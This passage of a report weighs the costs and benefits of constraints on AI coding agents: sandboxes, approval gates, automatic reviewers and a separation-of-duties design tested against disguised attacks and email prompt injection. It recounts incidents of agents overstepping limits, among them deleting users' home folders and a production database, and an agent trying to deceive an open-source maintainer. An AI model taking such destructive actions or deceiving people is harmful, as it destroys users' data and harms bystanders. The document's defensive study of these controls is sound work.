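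Someone also has to write the rules and adjust them. OpenAI (2026) gives examples from the configuration its staff use. One rule lets Codex view and list proposed code changes on GitHub without asking, another lets it inspect a cluster of servers, and a third blocks pastebin.com, where anyone can post text. Each rule takes a minute to write, but someone has to think of it first. OpenAI also tracks how often its network controls block or prompt to see where they need adjusting.

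Security staff can't use their monitoring software to see inside Cowork's virtual machine. A company that has promised its auditors live monitoring of every machine may therefore have to reject Cowork, even if the virtual machine contains the agent well.

Logs from the scaffold can restore some visibility. Codex can export user prompts, approval decisions, tool results and each connection the network proxy allowed or refused. If a conventional alert reports that a file changed, these logs can help show what the user had asked for. They are still weaker than monitoring in the operating system, because a scaffold doesn't capture everything a running script does.

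### Separated duties, measured

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured both the protection and the refusals that come with it. The design borrows a rule from accounting, that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. An action passes through four roles:

1. A planner drafts the action.
2. A policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person.
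3. An executor checks the approval and runs the action.
4. An auditor later reviews the log.

The gate approves a file for a single use and records its digest, a short code computed from the file's exact contents. The executor recomputes the digest before running the file, so the agent can't get one script approved and then swap in another.

Jing wrote 313 test cases, including 54 harmless tasks and 117 working attacks that disguise a forbidden command, for example by writing a file's path in an unusual form.

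| Configuration | Harmless tasks refused | Disguised attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 98.3% |
| A gate that inspects the text of commands | 0% | 43.6% |
| The full design without a sandbox | 0% | 30.8% |
| The full design with an operating-system sandbox | 11.1% | 7.7% |

All of the measured loss of usefulness came from adding the sandbox, as did much of the protection. The 11.1% loss is six tasks out of 54, which Jing traces to mismatched folder permissions. The gate allowed work in the temporary folder as well as the workspace, but the sandbox allowed writes only in the session's working folder. GitLab's agents had a similar problem until GitLab made the temporary folder writable. Some of this loss may therefore come from configuration and disappear once somebody notices and fixes the problem.

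With so few tasks, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. The last row comes from a simulation of the sandbox, which originally showed 11 refusals. Jing removed five after finding that the simulation had misclassified reads as writes. In a separate run on the real sandbox, 5 of 66 attacks had an effect. This is a similar rate to the simulation's, but the cases were often different. In one of those five, the agent deleted a file outside the workspace, on a different disk volume, without any error. Jing is the only author, built both the design and the test, and ran everything on one Windows machine.

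The zeros in the table also leave out interruptions to the user, because Jing counts a request for human approval as if the action went ahead. This assumption is cautious for attacks, but it means that a gate that interrupted the user on every harmless task would still score 0%.

The comparison with prompts has the same problem. Jing told three models to require approval before any dangerous action and had them judge a sample of the cases. The instruction gave very little protection. If a request for approval counts as permission, Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks and GPT-6 Astra let through all 59. The instruction also caused many interruptions. Opus 5 asked for confirmation in 28% of its calls on harmless tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked in 62.7%. Counting only failed tasks misses these interruptions and makes the instruction look less disruptive than the sandbox,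 since Opus 5 failed to execute only one of 30 harmless tasks.

Enforcement can also slow down as records build up. One kind of lookup in Jing's log took 676 milliseconds once the log had 50,000 lines. Changing how the program reads the log cut this to 228 milliseconds and made lookups of recent approvals almost instant.

### What counts as lost usefulness

CaMeL, a defence from 2025, has a different drawback. As Jing describes it, a privileged model sees only trusted instructions, a quarantined model handles untrusted data, and an interpreter enforces rules about what the program may do with each piece of data.

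Suppose a user asks for the monthly report to go to the address in Ana's last email. The privileged model can plan this without reading the email: find the message, get the address, and send the report. The quarantined model reads the email and picks out the address. If the email also contains an instruction to send the customer database, the privileged model never reads that instruction.

A planner that can't read email can't plan a task like "do whatever Ana asks in her email", because the steps depend on the email's contents. This restriction protects the user from malicious emails, so engineers can't remove it without losing that protection. A person could read the email and rephrase the request so that the agent can do the task, but this takes longer.

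Researchers often use AgentDojo to measure how much usefulness agents lose to a defence. The FORGE tests there compared the same agent with and without the defence. According to figures Jing cites, an agent using Task Shield, which checks whether each tool call serves the user's goal, completed 69.79% of AgentDojo's tasks, while 2.07% of attacks succeeded. Working out the loss in usefulness would also require the same agent's score without Task Shield.

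Completion rates can also make a useful constraint look harmful, because they include bad requests that agents fulfilled. The proxy tested by Millstone and colleagues reduced the share of requests that agents fulfilled but raised the share of useful work they completed safely. The increase was 21.8 percentage points in a weighted analysis (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2).

### Asking a person each time

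An owner could avoid many of these losses by letting the agent try anything and asking a person to approve each step. Claude Code began with a version of this. Its users approved 93% of requests, but most commands a coding agent proposes are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless.

Experienced users automatically approve actions about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They have moved from checking each step to intervening when something looks wrong. This seems a sensible use of attention, but it only works if the user notices the problem in time. Anthropic expects spotting problems to become harder as agents write more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once.

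To compare the options, suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, ten of which are overeager, meaning they go beyond what the user wanted.

- If a person reviews all of them and refuses 7%, she refuses 70 commands. These might include all ten bad ones. If her refusals have nothing to do with the danger, they will include fewer than one on average.
- If a sandbox reduces the requests by 84%, as Claude Code's did, she has 160 to read.
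- Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocks about 0.4% of benign commands and misses about 17% of overeager ones. It would wrongly stop about four commands, catch about eight of the ten bad ones and let two through.

Anthropic recommends running the automatic reviewer inside a sandbox rather than in place of one. The sandbox would then at least limit what the two missed commands could affect.

Trębacz and colleagues give a similar picture of Codex's reviewer, based on an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Without the reviewer, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so it stopped to wait for the user only three times. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

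A constraint that refuses a command outright, instead of asking for approval, can therefore increase the amount of work an agent does unattended. Suppose the Lisbon developer starts a job of 100 commands at six in the evening and the fifth needs her approval. The agent waits until she returns at nine the next morning. If the sandbox instead refuses the fifth command and the agent can manage without it, the other 99 may be finished by then.

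The owner also has to be willing to leave the agent unsupervised, which is easier when they know the worst it could do. Anthropic offers a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run without asking for approval, and says companies can use an agent far more widely if it can only read a database than if it can also write to it.

### When to tighten a constraint

An owner can compare the two sides directly. Let p be the chance that a run causes a loss, and L the size of the loss. After tightening, these become p′ and L′. If tightening prevents a share b of tasks, each worth v, then it is worthwhile when

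p × L − p′ × L′ > b × v

The left side is the fall in expected loss, and the right side is the value of the work the constraint prevents. The numbers in the following table are invented.

| Per run | Coding task | Payments task |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed constraint | Block all package downloads | Refuse any recipient the company has never paid |
| Chance of a loss before tightening | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
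| Chance of a loss after tightening | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Size of the loss | 500 dollars | 20,000 dollars |
| Fall in expected loss | 0.45 dollars | 18 dollars |
| Work prevented (1 task in 10, worth 20 dollars) | 2 dollars | 2 dollars |
| Decision | Leave the downloads open | Tighten |

The two agents behave equally well and the constraints block them equally often, so the decisions differ only because a bad payment costs forty times as much as a spoiled copy of the code.

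Since p can only be estimated, it helps to know how large an error would change the decision. If tightening removes 90% of the losses, blocking downloads is worthwhile only when more than about 1 coding run in 225 causes a loss, while the payments rule is worthwhile down to 1 run in 9,000. The owner of the payments agent could be overestimating p eightfold and still be right to tighten.

In the coding case, blocking the downloads would become worthwhile if the developer's laptop held a key to the live customer database and a leak would cost 20,000 dollars. Moving the key off the laptop would be better still, because the agent can do its work without it.

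The right side should also include the cost of writing and maintaining the rule. If the payments rule takes 10,000 dollars' worth of staff time and covers 1,000 runs, it adds 10 dollars to each run, and the comparison still favors tightening, 18 dollars to 12. Over only 500 runs it adds 20 dollars to each, and the rule no longer pays for itself. The loss from prevented work is smaller when the work is only postponed, as it often is. If an employee can make a refused payment herself in five minutes, the company loses only those five minutes, not the payment's value.

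This calculation is least reliable when the stakes are highest. A company that could go bankrupt from a single loss would do better to look at W(E), the worst loss the constraints allow, than at averages. An attacker who finds a method that works every time can also suddenly raise p to nearly 1. L usually includes only the owner's losses. If leaked records harm a company's customers and the company leaves that harm out of L, it will keep its constraints looser than the customers would want.

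### How inconvenience removes protection

The rule also depends on the constraint staying on. Codex has a mode called `danger-full-access`, which OpenAI says removes the file and network boundaries. In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues warned that frequent approvals frustrate users, often make long background sessions impossible, and lead people to switch to this mode.

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family on 9 July. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*, the technology investor Matt Shumer soon reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted nearly all the files on his Mac. A few days later, the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported losing an entire production database. Lemos had earlier defended the model in an internal discussion and blamed Shumer's configuration for the deleted files.

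Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex engineering team, explained the deletions in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). OpenAI had investigated a handful of reports and found that the deletions most commonly happened in full-access mode, with neither the sandbox nor the automatic reviewer switched on. The model tried to change `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, to point to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This can happen if the new value doesn't apply where the delete command runs, because the command then still targets the real home folder and everything in it.

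In the default mode, Codex can write only inside the project folder, so the operating system should have refused to delete the home folder. Vaughan (2026) claims in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that none of the reported deletions happened with the sandbox or approval settings in place. OpenAI's wording, "most commonly," allows for exceptions. Even a working sandbox would have let the agent delete the project.

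The model's tendencies also contributed. Mediafax reports that in OpenAI's simulated tests, GPT-5.6 took actions users would neither expect nor accept, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5 did. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that system prompts urging the model to be persistent made this worse. OpenAI said the deletions were extremely rare but should not happen even in full-access mode.

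None of these accounts explains why Shumer and Lemos gave the agent such wide access, so the link between inconvenience and their losses is an inference. The inference is plausible because OpenAI had described the same pattern less than three months earlier.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate. If a constraint removes a share r of the expected loss when it is on, and users switch it off in a share u of runs, the share it removes overall is

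(1 − u) × r

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strict sandbox removes 90% of the expected loss when it is on, but users switch it off in 30% of runs. It then removes 63% overall. A milder sandbox that removes 80% when on, and that users switch off in only 5% of runs, removes 76% overall. The milder sandbox prevents more loss because users leave it on more often. The real difference may be larger, since users probably switch the sandbox off for their most ambitious tasks.

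An administrator can prevent users from giving an agent full access. OpenAI's configuration for its own staff permits only the read-only and project-folder modes, and employees can't override it. OpenAI combines this with the automatic reviewer and a list of commands that need no approval, which presumably makes the restriction easier to tolerate. If a company forbids full access without such measures, its staff may run a different agent on their own laptops.

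Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), citing The Decoder, reports that OpenAI also responded by making Codex check the target of a deletion command before running it. This check barely inconveniences users, so they have little reason to disable it, but it might miss a deletion made by a script the agent wrote.

Users of other companies' agents have lost files in much the same way. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude Fable for a script to clean up after his agents. Fable proposed extra code to avoid deleting files still in use, and Guillemot found the result far too complicated. Anthropic's harness then flagged the script as risky and switched to older models, ending with Claude Opus 4.8. A test of the deletion safeguards correctly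 identified the home folder as dangerous to delete, but its cleanup step then deleted the folder because both steps used the same variable name. Guillemot recovered most of his data from Git, session logs and other sources.

Tom's Hardware suspects that the switch to a weaker model contributed, since Fable might have detected the clash. One case can't confirm this, but a safeguard that makes an agent less capable may also lead it to make more honest mistakes.

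### Whether wider access is worth its risk

Anthropic argues for wider access from its own experience. It now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier, and says its developers are more productive as a result. As agents take over work that used to need a person or a team, refusing them access means giving up more. This raises v in the decision rule, so a constraint that was worthwhile last year may no longer be.

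Anthropic sells these agents, and it supports the claim without measuring the extra productivity or counting the outages that the wider access caused. Its argument also depends on p falling as models and safeguards improve, and Anthropic says p has fallen steadily. The comparison between GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 suggests that a newer model can be worse in this respect, at least at another company. An owner who widened access because of the older model's record would have underestimated the risk.

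The opposing case is stronger when the loss falls on people who never agreed to the risk. During AISI's tests, an agent tried to deceive an open-source maintainer, who gained nothing from the tests. By contrast, an Anthropic engineer whose agent takes down an internal service works for the company that gains from the agent's speed.

People who disagree about wider access often have different losses in mind. If an agent can take down an internal service that restarts in ten minutes, its owner can learn from a few accidents and adjust the constraints. If another agent can send out patients' medical records, even one accident may be too many. It could be reasonable to give the first agent wide access and refuse it to the second, even if the first causes ten times as many incidents.
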